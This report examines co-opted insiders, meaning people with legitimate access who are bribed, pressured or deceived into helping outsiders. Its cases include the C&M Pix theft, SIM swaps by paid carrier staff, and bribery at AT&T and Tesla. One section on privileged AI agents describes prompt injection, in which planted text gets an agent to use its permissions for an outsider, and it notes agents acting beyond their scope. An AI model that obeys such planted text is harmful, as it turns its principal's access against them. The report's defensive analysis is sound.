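# Co-opted insiders: how outsiders bribe or manipulate the people and AI agents that hold access

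## What a co-opted insider is

A co-opted insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who uses that access for an outsider because the outsider paid, pressured or deceived them. Security specialists treat this as one kind of insider threat, a category that also includes employees who steal for themselves or make mistakes. Outsiders can also manipulate AI agents, which are programs built on AI models. Organisations grant these agents permissions to carry out tasks such as answering mail or changing code.

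A 2025 case in Brazil involved a human insider. C&M Software connects banks to Brazil's central bank and to Pix, the country's instant payment system. According to Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025), which draws on press and police accounts, someone approached a junior developer at C&M in a São Paulo bar in March and gave him nearly $1,000 for his login. In May he received about $2,000 more and instructions for commands to enter on the company's servers. Between 2 and 7 a.m. on 30 June, the attackers made 166 transfers totaling 541 million reais (about $97 million) from one client's reserve account. Other clients also lost money, and press estimates of the total range from $72 million to $716 million. Police arrested the developer within days and say he admitted selling his credentials, according to Associated Press' *Police in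 Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025). No court had ruled on the police account when these reports came out.

An insider is a person or AI agent that an organisation has given access to its systems. The developer became an insider when C&M hired him and, according to the police, a co-opted insider when he began using his access for the group. The man in the bar was the recruiter, which in this report means either the outsider who wants the access or any go-between who makes the approach.

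### What the outsider gains

To break into a company, an attacker has to find a flaw in an exposed system or obtain a password, then move from an ordinary account to one with the permissions they need. An insider can supply part of this, either by giving the outsider a login or by carrying out an authorised action for them. The hackers in the C&M case apparently bought both kinds of help. Greig, in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, reports that they walked the developer through creating separate accounts and enabling remote access.

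The developer's access meant the group didn't have to break in, but it still had to supply the expertise. Apura's analysts, who label their reconstruction an assumption, think the group then mapped C&M's transfer system and found the digital keys that client banks use to sign their payments. They also think the planning took months and required close knowledge of how Brazilian banks settle with one another.

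A co-opted insider also gives the outsider cover, because a log records which account did what but not for whose benefit. In the C&M theft, the payment messages had correct signatures and real money behind them, and the central system does not check for fraud because its design assumes the sending bank has already done so. In Apura Cyber Intelligence's timeline, the early alarms all came from outside C&M. Two cryptocurrency platforms noticed odd purchases shortly after midnight, and at 4 a.m. an employee of another bank telephoned the victim to say that a very large sum had just arrived. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from an honest mistake or a hijacked account.

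### Payment, pressure and deception

Recruiters have three ways of getting an insider to act, and the main difference between them is what the insider knows.

Someone who takes money knows that they are doing wrong, even if they don't know how serious the consequences will be. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that the C&M developer knew the sums involved. Someone who is blackmailed or threatened also knows that they are doing wrong, but does it unwillingly. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual analysis of security incidents with almost a hundred contributing organisations, calls the coercion of employees under-explored and offers one indirect number. NetClean, a contributor with software on almost 270,000 work computers, found that roughly 1 in 500 employees had opened seriously compromising material,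 such as extremist or exploitative content, on a work device. This is a rough measure of how many employees could be blackmailed, and it doesn't show how many were.

A deceived insider does not know they are helping an attacker. In a pattern that Verizon describes as common, attackers sign an employee up for a flood of spam, then pose as the company's help desk in a chat message and offer to fix the problem if the employee shares access to their desktop.

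Whether insiders know they are being recruited matters because someone who understands the offer can refuse or report it, and someone who knowingly accepts has a reason to hide what follows. A deceived employee has no offer to refuse and, once the trick comes to light, no reason to hide it other than embarrassment.

The labels can be hard to separate in practice. C&M attributed its breach to "social engineering", the usual term for manipulating people into giving up access, while the police described a sale. But by the company's own account, the stranger said he was connected to hackers and promised the developer money, so payment seems the better description.

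All of these people differ from the insider who acts for reasons of their own. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mentions employees who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Others copy files to take to their next employer. Nobody recruited them, so there is no approach for a colleague to notice or for the employee to report, and they are limited to what they can manage alone. A junior developer with a grudge might have damaged C&M's systems, but he would have struggled to spread half a billion reais across more than a hundred accounts by morning. An employee who goes looking for a buyer falls in between, because nobody approached them, but they serve an outsider once they find one.

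### The official definitions

Official definitions of insider threat are broad and getting broader. CISA defines it as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT division has long studied insider incidents, defines it similarly. Its *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) describes insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation.

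Until May 2023, NPSA, the British government's technical authority on personnel security, defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. NPSA explained that its research had found harm from unintentional as well as deliberate acts, and that most definitions in the literature were based on access rather than malice. Unlike the old definition, the new one includes an employee whom a caller tricks into resetting a password.

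CISA defines a "collusive threat" as a subset of malicious threats in which one or more insiders collaborate with an external actor to compromise an organisation, and adds that cybercriminals frequently do the recruiting. The bribed developer fits this definition exactly. CISA divides unintentional threats into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accident. Opening an infected attachment counts as an accident, as does mistyping an email address, although an adversary planned only the first. The blackmailed employee fits none of these categories well, since CISA describes intentional threats as acts for personal benefit or out of personal grievance. CISA classifies insiders by their state of mind, so those who act because of an outsider are spread across its categories.

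### How common collusion is

Verizon has the best recent numbers, and they make collusion look very rare. The 2026 edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Internal actors appear in 12% of them, down from 18% a year earlier, and many of those cases are mistakes. Deliberate abuse of access, which Verizon calls Privilege Misuse, accounts for 766 breaches, or between 3% and 4% of the total. Verizon's *Executive Summary 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts that share at 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in the 2024 edition. Among the 766 breaches, the most common motive was convenience (60%), as when someone emails company files to a private account to work from home. Financial motives accounted for 33%.

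The data has no separate count of collusion. The closest figures are for who took part in those 766 breaches: internal actors in 100%, external actors in 1% (about eight breaches), and "multiple" actors also in 1%. Social engineering, where an outsider deceives people instead of bribing them, made up 16% of all breaches in the same data, or around 3,500.

These figures probably undercount bribery, so they don't show that deception is hundreds of times more common. Paid insiders hide what they do, and Verizon notes that misuse is hard to catch in real time because the person is using access that the employer granted. It attributes part of the recent decline in misuse to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can detect and report malicious insiders. A password bought from an employee also looks like a stolen one to the victim. Use of stolen credentials is the most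 common action in attacks on web applications, one of Verizon's larger categories. Verizon says that how attackers obtained those credentials is often unknown, so some may have come from employees who sold them.

The breach figures also leave out offers that employees turn down and report, as a Tesla employee did in 2020, because Verizon counts an event as a breach only if disclosure of data to an unauthorised party is confirmed. Companies may also settle embarrassing cases privately. On the other hand, some of the eight breaches may not have involved collusion, since an employee and an outsider can both play a part in a breach without one having recruited the other. The figure is evidence that investigators seldom document collusion, but it is weak evidence of how often collusion happens.

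Surveys do not measure how often outsiders recruit insiders. SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had suffered insider-related data loss over 18 months, but that figure includes carelessness and does not count recruited staff separately.

### Multi-factor authentication, ransomware and limits on access

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent by text message or an approval on a phone. It makes a stolen password much less useful, which gives an outsider a reason to look for someone who can supply the second proof or arrange a way around it. C&M said there were signs that the attackers had used credentials or authentication mechanisms beyond the developer's own login, but its investigators were still examining this when Apura published. Many organisations still have accounts that need only a password. In one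 set of cloud accounts that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account with multi-factor authentication switched off.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files, making them unusable without a key that the attackers offer to sell. Many of the extortion gangs behind it also copy the data and threaten to publish it. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches in its 2026 data, up from 44%. Sixty-nine percent of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875. Every ransomware attack requires access to the organisation's systems, which an insider can sell.

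Organisations can limit how much any one insider has to offer. Least privilege means giving each person or agent only the access that its task needs, so a recruiter who wins over a junior employee gets only that employee's access. This is hard to do in practice. Cloud systems have so many separate permissions that Verizon calls informed least-privilege decisions almost impossible under normal time pressure, and in its data on suppliers' cloud systems, fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Two-person approval means that two people must consent to a sensitive action. A recruiter then has to corrupt or fool both of them, provided that the second person really checks what they are approving. At C&M, the stolen signing keys were accepted as the client banks' consent, and no second person had to agree before the money left.

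### The privileged AI agent

A privileged AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools and has permissions an outsider lacks, such as the ability to read private mail or change a company's code. It is supposed to follow the instructions of its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but it also reads a lot of material written by others. An outsider who cannot open a company's mailbox can still send a message to it. If an agent reads that message and treats a sentence in it as an instruction, the outsider can use the agent's permissions without logging in. This technique is called prompt injection.

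Official guidance has not yet caught up with AI agents that outsiders manipulate. CISA revised its main guide to insider threats in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. Several security executives who spoke to SecureWorld wanted to go further. Booth would count AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors, and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust would explicitly apply least privilege to them. Both work for companies that sell tools for managing accounts and permissions, which is a reason to treat their proposals with some caution but not to dismiss them.

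Haber also warned of agents acting "beyond their intended scope" with no human intent behind it. The nearest human counterpart is an employee who goes wrong without being recruited. An agent that an outsider has manipulated is more like the C&M developer, at least in the logs, where valid permissions produce ordinary-looking entries. It is much less clear whether the two are alike in other ways, and so whether the human cases are a guide to manipulated agents. Deception seems the obvious way to manipulate an agent, but it is unclear what a bribe or a threat would mean to one, or whether an agent can notice and report a suspicious approach as an employee can.

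## Mobile-carrier staff paid to move phone numbers

Many banks, email services and cryptocurrency exchanges text customers codes for multi-factor authentication and password resets, so anyone who receives a customer's texts can get past these checks. A SIM swap moves a customer's phone number to a SIM card that someone else controls, and the customer's calls and texts then go to that person. The SIM is a chip, removable or built into the phone, that identifies the subscriber to the carrier's network. Carriers routinely move numbers between SIMs for customers who lose or replace their phones, and their shop and call-centre staff have permission to do it.

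Some attackers get a phone number moved by posing as the customer, and others trick carrier staff into giving up their logins. Attackers who pay an employee don't have to fool anyone at the carrier.

### How a paid SIM swap works

Kenneth Carter worked in an AT&T shop in Portland, Oregon, from May 2018 to November 2019 and performed SIM swaps for a hacker, according to his plea agreement as reported in Townhall's *Fired AT&T Employee's Fraud Scheme Ends in Federal Prison* (2026).

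To choose victims, one of Carter's partners first looked for people whose bank accounts had online access, then obtained their phone numbers and personal details. When investigators searched Carter's home in November 2019, they found one victim's name, phone number and Social Security number. Other groups look for cryptocurrency owners, as did the four men described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Men Sentenced To Federal Prison For Sim-Swapping Scheme Based In Orlando* (2023).

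The partner then sent the details to Carter. Such messages can be very short. For each swap, Stephen Defiore, a sales representative at a carrier that prosecutors call Phone Company A, received the customer's phone number, a four-digit PIN and the new SIM card's number, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Phone Company Employee Sentenced to Three Months Probation*.

Carter used the victim's details to make AT&T's system replace the old SIM with the new one, as if the customer had asked for it. After such a swap, the victim's phone loses its connection, and the phone with the new SIM receives the victim's calls and texts.

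Once the group controlled the number, it had the bank text password reset information and login codes to a phone that Carter and his partners held. They forwarded the messages to the person breaking into the account. This step works the same way however the attackers obtain the SIM card, and it also works on accounts that hold no money. When a group took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a member named Council put the SIM card into a newly bought iPhone, photographed the reset code and passed it on. He then returned the phone for cash, according to the US Department of Justice. The group's false post about Bitcoin funds moved the price of Bitcoin by more than $1,000.

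Finally, Carter's partner logged in to the victims' bank accounts and wired money out, including $99,528 from one victim to an account in Portugal. The group tried to steal at least $593,963 from three victims, but fraud teams at several banks stopped other transfers before the money went overseas. Thieves who take cryptocurrency usually avoid this obstacle because no bank can hold the payment.

An employee who already has the number, the PIN and the new SIM's details only has to make one routine change, which should take a few minutes. The resulting entry in the customer system looks like one for a customer who has bought a new phone. Defiore and Carter only had to do something their jobs already included, whereas the developer in the C&M theft had to run unfamiliar commands and open remote access.

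Victims are also slow to find out. According to *United States of America v. Jonathan Katz*, the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document for a New Jersey store manager, victims do not receive alerts about logins from unfamiliar devices because their phones are no longer connected to their accounts. They may mistake the loss of signal for an ordinary network fault.

This cover lasts only until a victim complains, because the carrier can then look up which employee's login made the change. The person who ordered the swap is harder to identify because they never touch the carrier's system. Payment can also expose the employee. Investigators traced the bitcoin that Katz received to his own cryptocurrency account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Burlington County Man Charged with Cell Phone SIM Swap Scheme* (2021).

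### Pay, losses and sentences

US prosecutors have published details of several cases in which carrier employees took part in SIM swaps. The sums in the table are not fully comparable, because prosecutors report the amount stolen in some cases and the amount the group tried to steal in others.

| Insider | Pay | Customers affected | Money involved | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Defiore, sales representative | About $500 a day, $2,325 in total | At least 19 | $77,417.50 in restitution | Three months' probation and a year of home confinement (2021) | U.S. Department of Justice |
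| Jonathan Katz, store manager in New Jersey | $5,000 plus a share of profits | Five | $4,426 in forfeited proceeds sought | Guilty plea in March 2024, with sentencing set for July 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice and, for the number of customers, Commsrisk |
| Coury Badnell, manager in Orlando | Not given | Not given | More than $509,475 stolen | 27 months in prison (2023) | U.S. Department of Justice |
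| Kenneth Carter, AT&T shop employee in Portland | A cut of typically $1,000 to $2,000 per swap | Three identified, plus others | At least $593,963 in intended losses | 16 months in prison (2026) | Townhall |

Accounts of Defiore's pay conflict. Thubron, in *Former mobile carrier worker sentenced for role in SIM-swapping attacks*, reports bribes of around $500 per swap, but the Justice Department's page gives $500 per day, and its other figures support that version. Defiore received $2,325 in twelve payments over three weeks in October and November 2018, which is at most about $122 per customer. Nineteen swaps at $500 each would have come to $9,500, about four times what he received.

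The judge ordered Defiore to pay 33 times that amount in restitution. One victim was a New Orleans doctor, whose number was moved to an iPhone held by Richard Li, then a teenager or barely out of his teens. Li and his partners took more than $57,000 in cryptocurrency from the doctor, according to CoinDesk's *California Man Must Pay $61K in Restitution for SIM Swap Scam* (2022). Li received three years of probation and had to repay about $61,000, less than Defiore, although his scam targeted at least 40 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Resident Sentenced to 3 Years of Probation*.

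Sources differ on what Katz sold. According to the charging document, he agreed in May 2021 to hand over his username and password for $5,000 and a percentage of the profits, and sent the credentials through an encrypted messaging service two days after the talks began. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Telecommunications Company Manager Admits Role in SIM Swapping Scheme* (2024) instead describes Katz making the swaps himself. Commsrisk, a trade site on telecoms fraud, reports that he was to receive $1,000 in bitcoin for each of five customer accounts, plus a percentage. That also comes to $5,000 before the percentage, so the two accounts may describe the same deal.

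An employee who performs each swap can refuse the next one, but someone who buys the employee's login can keep using it until the carrier notices or the password changes. Katz was a manager, so anyone using his login could change any customer account he had access to. The offence carries a maximum of five years in prison.

Badnell is a less certain example of a co-opted insider. Prosecutors describe him as a conspirator who used his position to bypass the carrier's security procedures, but they don't mention a bribe or say who approached whom. The group's plan depended on him, and he received the longest sentence. The three others, who did not have his access, received 24, 15 and 8 months. The announcement doesn't include the judge's reasons for the different terms.

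Organisers can receive much longer sentences. Kimionte Bennett, who coordinated a series of swaps from Texas, got 70 months in prison and was ordered to repay $1,769,438 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Waxahachie Man Sentenced to 70 Months in Federal Prison*). A 24-year-old British member of the hacking group Scattered Spider got six years for his part in thefts of about 120 million Swedish kronor in cryptocurrency through phishing and SIM swaps (Stenlund, 2026, *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort*). Both men took part in much larger thefts than Defiore or Carter did, so the longer sentences don't show that courts go easier on insiders.

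The amount an employee earns for moving a number has little to do with the victim's loss. A group called The Community bribed carrier staff and also impersonated customers on the phone. Malware News' *Member of group connected to multi-million-dollar cryptocurrency theft sentenced* reports that individual victims lost from under $2,000 to over $5 million. Three of the nine people charged had worked for telecom companies. An employee who sees only a phone number, a PIN and a SIM number can't tell how much the victim stands to lose.

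Prosecution can also come late. *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Carter lost his job in 2019, pleaded guilty in March 2026 and was sentenced that September. The newest court cases can therefore describe conditions at the carriers from years earlier, and they leave out anyone investigators never identified.

### How Muhammad Fahd moved from bribes to malware

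Muhammad Fahd paid AT&T employees to unlock phones rather than move numbers. AT&T sold expensive phones at a discount or on instalments and locked them to its network. An unlocked phone worked on other networks, so its owner could stop paying AT&T for the phone and the service.

In the summer of 2012, Fahd used the name Frank Zhang to contact an employee of AT&T's call centre in Bothell, Washington, through Facebook, and offered the employee large sums to secretly unlock phones. He also asked the employee to recruit colleagues, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*.

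Fahd required recruits to set up fake businesses, open bank accounts for them and write an invoice for every deposit, so that the bribes looked like income from real services. He made the money back by selling unlocks on a website, SwiftUnlocks.com. He paid more than $1 million in bribes, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*.

In the spring of 2013, AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made it harder for the bribed employees to unlock phones for Fahd. The Record reports that those employees left or lost their jobs around this time. Fahd then hired a software developer to write malware that could unlock phones from inside AT&T's network.

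Bribed employees gave Fahd confidential information about AT&T's computers and unlocking procedures, then installed a program that recorded what people typed. The program collected other employees' logins and details of the network, which the developer used to adapt the malware to AT&T's systems. A later version of the malware was a remote-access tool that let Fahd unlock phones from Pakistan.

At first, Fahd paid for single actions, and each one needed an employee who was willing and able to perform it. After 2013 he paid employees to get malware onto the company's machines, which gave him lasting access and meant he needed much less from them afterward. The malware also secretly captured the logins of colleagues who had taken no money.

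AT&T's new system made illicit unlocking harder. But call-centre employees could still misuse their access in other ways, such as running unauthorised software on company computers, and Fahd paid them to do that instead. Least privilege would have to restrict those abilities as well as the unlocking function.

AT&T discovered the scheme after its engineers noticed a very large number of unlocks coming from the Bothell call centre. In 2015 the company investigated, fired and sued employees over the malware, and found the link to Fahd's website. US authorities charged Fahd in 2017, and police arrested him in Hong Kong in 2018. He pleaded guilty in September 2020 and was sentenced to 12 years in prison in 2021. The judge noted that he had continued the scheme after learning that law enforcement was investigating him.

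AT&T calculated that the group had unlocked 1,900,033 phones and that the company had lost $201,497,430.94 as a result, or about $106 per phone. The court ordered Fahd to repay roughly $200.6 million. Orders against bribed employees in related cases covered the remaining $877,000 or so.

This kind of monitoring would have had much less evidence to detect in the SIM-swap cases. Nineteen swaps in three weeks is less than one a day, which might not stand out in the records of a salesperson who routinely replaces SIM cards. A carrier would have to look for other signs, such as a swap for a customer who isn't in the shop or a burst of password resets right after the swap.

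Outsiders can also gain lasting access without paying anyone. Argishti Khudaverdyan, who owned a phone shop, made more than $25 million unlocking phones with logins he got by deceiving carrier staff, according to Dark Reading's *T-Mobile Carrier Scammer Gets Decade in the Slammer* (2022). Daniel Junk, a SIM swapper, registered his own computer on T-Mobile's network and stayed logged in to the company's SIM-activation tool for months, according to PhoneArena's *AT&T and T-Mobile were tricked into granting access to customer info*.

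### Offers sent by text message

In April 2024, T-Mobile employees around the United States received texts offering them $300 for each SIM swap and asking interested staff to get in touch on Telegram, a messaging app. The Mobile Report, a site that covers the company, first reported the offer. The texts came from many numbers with different area codes, which would have made them hard to block.

One version, which Gatlan quotes, reads "I'm looking to pay someone up to $300 per sim swap done". The sender claimed to have found the number in T-Mobile's employee directory. Former employees also received the texts, according to Android Authority's *T-Mobile employees report being lured into scamming customers* (2024), so the sender may have used an old list. T-Mobile denied that its systems had been breached and said it was still investigating the messages, according to a statement quoted in Security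 Boulevard's *SIM Swappers Try Bribing T-Mobile and Verizon Staff $300* (2024).

Gatlan reports that Verizon staff described texts similar to those sent to T-Mobile staff, and that an employee of Charter Communications, a cable and mobile company, was offered $100 for an email reset. Controlling an email account can be as useful as controlling a phone number, since many services send password resets by email.

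Fahd had approached an employee under a false name and asked for introductions to others. Whoever sent the 2024 texts could contact a whole workforce for very little money and needed only one person to accept. But anyone who refused could report the offer, and the story became public because recipients posted the texts on Reddit and sent tips to The Mobile Report. Nobody has published how many employees accepted.

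The offers have continued. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile rep receives shocking request in a text message* describes an employee who turned down several requests from the same recruiter. The recruiter offered to supply customers' email addresses or phone numbers and wanted their postal addresses and other account details in return. TmoNews' *SIM Swap Scam Attempt Reportedly Targeted a T-Mobile Employee* covers the same approach. Such details would help at the earliest stage of a swap, when the group picks its victims and gathers information about them, and an employee may see looking up an address as less serious than moving a phone number. PhoneArena also mentions a price of $500 for a completed swap.

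In 2024, a T-Mobile community manager said that continuing security updates were making it harder for staff who might "play along" with such offers. The manager was replying to *tmobile employees selling our information*, a thread that Raughammer started on the company's customer forum. The reply is the company's own assurance and gives no figures on whether fewer swaps succeed.

### What the FBI's complaint figures show

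The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has three years of figures on SIM swaps:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | about $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | about $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | about $17,900 |

Complaints fell by a tenth between 2023 and 2025, while losses fell by almost two-thirds. The typical theft may have become smaller, but the average loss also depends heavily on a few very large cases. One victim of The Community lost an amount equal to more than a quarter of the 2025 total.

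SIM swaps made up about 0.1% of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received in 2025. CyberScoop notes that they made up 10% of complaints in the FBI's narrower "cyber threats" category, which also includes ransomware and data breaches.

These figures include only SIM swaps that victims report to the FBI, and they don't separate swaps by bribed employees from swaps by deceived employees or by impostors. Some victims may never learn that a SIM swap caused their loss. Someone whose bank account was emptied could instead report account takeover, for which the FBI counted about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses in 2025. The data suggests that reported SIM-swap losses are falling, but it can't show whether bribery at carriers is also falling.

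### The FCC's rules on SIM swaps

In 2023, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, adopted rules against SIM swaps and against port-out fraud, in which a criminal moves a victim's number to a different carrier. According to the law firm HWG (2023), carriers' main duties are to verify a customer's identity before changing a SIM, have a process for failed checks, notify customers of requests, offer an account lock, train employees and keep records. The rules protect both prepaid and contract customers, and they also apply to companies that resell another carrier's service.

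The FCC (2023) set 8 January 2024 as the effective date for part of the rules and delayed the rest indefinitely, because sections that require companies to collect information need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In July 2024, after three industry associations asked for relief, the FCC suspended the compliance deadline for all of the rules until that office finished its review (tlp.law, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024).

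The budget office gave its approval on 15 January 2025. Nelson Mullins, another law firm, wrote afterward that the rules would take effect only once the FCC published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The large fall in reported losses between 2023 and 2024 thus came before carriers had to comply, although some may have made changes in advance.

The rules would help less against a bribed employee than against an impostor. An identity check protects the customer only if the employee doing it is honest or the system enforces it. Defiore's partner gave him a PIN for each customer, Carter had his victims' personal details, and Badnell used his position to get around the carrier's procedures. Training is useful for staff who might be fooled, but less so for those who take money for a swap, because they already know it is wrong.

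Notices and locks are more promising because they can involve the customer. A warning sent before the number moves gives the owner a chance to object, but a text sent afterwards goes to the thief. An account lock works similarly to two-person approval if only the customer can remove it. If a shop manager can override the lock, an outsider only needs to recruit a manager, and both Katz and Badnell were managers.

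The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, supported the rules but asked the FCC in its comments for stronger identity checks, no delay to the effective date, and a requirement that carriers report fraud. Such reports could fill a gap in the FBI's figures if they recorded whether an employee made the swap and whether they were paid to.

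## The 2020 offer to a Tesla employee

In August 2020, a Russian man named Egor Kriuchkov offered $500,000 to an employee of Tesla's battery factory near Reno, Nevada, to put malware on the company's network. He later raised the offer to $1 million. Kriuchkov's group planned to copy Tesla's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI recorded most of the bargaining that followed. Investigators could therefore listen to the recruiter as he bargained, whereas in the SIM-swap cases they had to reconstruct the deals afterwards.

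Most of the details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn affidavit by FBI agent Michael Hughes. For events before 7 August, Hughes relied on the employee's account, WhatsApp messages, and travel and hotel records. For later events he also had recordings in Russian, which he cites from summary translations. His affidavit only had to justify an arrest, and he notes that it omits some of what he knew. The court papers don't name the company, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed that Tesla was the target, as Pressman reported in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (2020).

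### From a WhatsApp message to a bar in Reno

Kriuchkov and the employee knew each other from 2016. On 16 July 2020, Kriuchkov messaged the employee on WhatsApp, using a number from a mutual acquaintance. He wrote that he was coming to the United States and would drive from California to Nevada to visit. The employee invited him to come before 7 August. Charles Finfrock, who worked on Tesla's insider-threat team, says in *Human Intelligence Recruitment of an Employee to Deliver Ransomware with Charles Finfrock* (2021), a podcast from the security company Nisos, that the acquaintance had first asked the employee for permission to share his number.

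Kriuchkov landed in New York on 28 July with a tourist visa, bought a phone, flew to San Francisco and drove a rented Toyota to Nevada. On 1 August he went with the employee and two of the employee's associates to Emerald Pools in California, and the next day the four went to Lake Tahoe. Kriuchkov paid for everything and said he had won money gambling at his hotel. He also avoided photographs. When the others wanted a group picture at sunset, he said he would just remember the view, though he eventually gave in. Hughes writes that criminals and intelligence collectors often spend lavishly on people they hope to recruit. Finfrock guesses that Kriuchkov used the weekend to revive the friendship and judge how much risk the employee would accept.

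On 3 August, Kriuchkov took the employee to dinner alone and then to a bar, where they drank heavily until last call. He stacked his phone on top of the employee's and put both at arm's length. Then he said he had come to the country to see the employee and worked for a "group" that paid employees to put malware on their companies' networks.

The employee could either plug in a thumb drive or open an email attachment. The group would also flood Tesla's systems with traffic from many computers (a distributed denial-of-service attack) to keep the security staff busy while the malware copied data out. The employee would get $500,000 in cash or bitcoin for his help. When he hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own fee. He told the employee to think it over for a few days and not to tell anyone.

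The employee did not have a technical job or any special permissions. Finfrock suspects that the group chose him because Kriuchkov already knew him and because he could physically reach the network. Least privilege would have been only a partial defence, since the group mainly needed a computer on which to start the malware. Kriuchkov later said that the employee would also have to describe Tesla's network authorisations and procedures, much as Fahd's recruits had done at AT&T, so that the group could tailor the malware.

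### Why the employee reported the offer

The employee told his manager, who told the site's security officer, who called Finfrock. Finfrock checked whether the employee had a habit of making odd reports, then spoke to the security officer, the manager and finally the employee, all within hours. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, the employee told the company, which promptly contacted the FBI, though in some press accounts, including Pressman's, he went to the FBI directly. By 7 August, four days after the conversation in the bar, agents were watching and recording.

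In a footnote to the affidavit, Hughes says the employee cooperated with the FBI out of patriotism towards the United States and a sense of obligation to his employer. The employee had no criminal record, and he neither asked for nor was offered money or immigration help for cooperating. The footnote is partly meant to persuade a judge that he is a reliable informant, so it is not neutral, but it is the most direct evidence available of his motives.

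Finfrock gives much of the credit to the company's training, which had prepared staff to report such approaches. He worked on the team responsible for insider threats, so he has some interest in that explanation. Training can explain how the employee knew whom to tell, but it less clearly explains why he turned down half a million dollars, a refusal Finfrock himself calls the company's luckiest break.

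### How Kriuchkov answered the fear of getting caught

At about 3 a.m. on 7 August, Kriuchkov messaged the employee asking to meet after his shift. The employee tried to put him off, but Kriuchkov replied that he hadn't driven for 12 hours to go without a meeting. They met in Kriuchkov's rental car outside a petrol station in Reno, where the employee told him how worried he had been about the request.

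Kriuchkov had several answers, all of which are a recruiter's unproven claims:

- He said that the group's oldest project had taken place three and a half years earlier, and that the insider still worked for the company.
- He said that technical staff would make sure nobody could trace the malware to the employee.
- He offered to make the attack look like the work of a colleague, if there was someone the employee wanted to "teach a lesson".
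- He said that Tesla's security staff would notice the flood of traffic and believe that the attack had failed.

Ten days later he added that one member of the group was a hacker who held a senior job at a Russian government bank, specialised in encryption and would help hide the malware's origin.

Hughes reports these statements without confirming any of them. Kriuchkov needed the employee to feel safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He also admitted he didn't understand the technical side very well and claimed to have taken part in only two projects, so he may not have known whether some of his assurances were true. Finfrock found the story plausible but could not tell whether the group was trying this technique for the first time or the twentieth.

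Some of the reassurances also gave the employee reasons to worry. If the group would frame a colleague on request, it could frame him too. Kriuchkov had named companies that the group had supposedly attacked and then, before phoning a partner, asked the employee not to mention this on the call. The employee could conclude that Kriuchkov would be just as indiscreet about him.

### Why neither side wanted to go first

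At the same meeting on 7 August, the employee said he would need $1 million. Kriuchkov was sympathetic but had to ask the group. He said he was due to receive $500,000 himself and would give up $300,000 to $450,000 of it. At another point he said that even $50,000 to $100,000 would be enough for him.

The employee then asked for $50,000 in advance, because otherwise he might install the malware and never get paid. Kriuchkov called this reasonable but said he had only $10,000 with him. He also asked what would stop the employee from taking the advance and doing nothing. The employee answered that the group would surely find some leverage over him.

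This is a general problem with bribes. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, point out that courts don't enforce corrupt agreements, so each partner has to worry that the other will cheat or denounce them. The two economists describe several substitutes for a court:

- One partner can hand over something valuable as collateral, which economists also call a "hostage".
- A partner with a reputation for keeping promises has something to lose by cheating.
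- People who expect to keep doing business together may behave well now to protect their future income.
- An existing relationship, such as working for the same firm or belonging to the same political party, can make promises easier to enforce.

Lambsdorff and Teksoz wrote about politicians, officials and contractors, but their analysis fits this case well. Kriuchkov and the employee had little connection beyond an old acquaintance. The group's reputation, if it had one, rested on secret crimes that the employee couldn't check. The two sides also had no prospect of repeat business, since the employee was to install the malware once and collect the money. Defiore, the sales representative who carried out SIM swaps, received his money in small instalments, so if his partner had stopped paying, he could have stopped moving numbers and lost very little. A single installation of malware is much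 harder to split into small exchanges.

Kriuchkov said the group had to pay $250,000 for malware written specifically for Tesla's network, and that preparing it would take ten to twelve days once they had a deal. If that was true, an employee who backed out late would have cost the group far more than the $50,000 advance.

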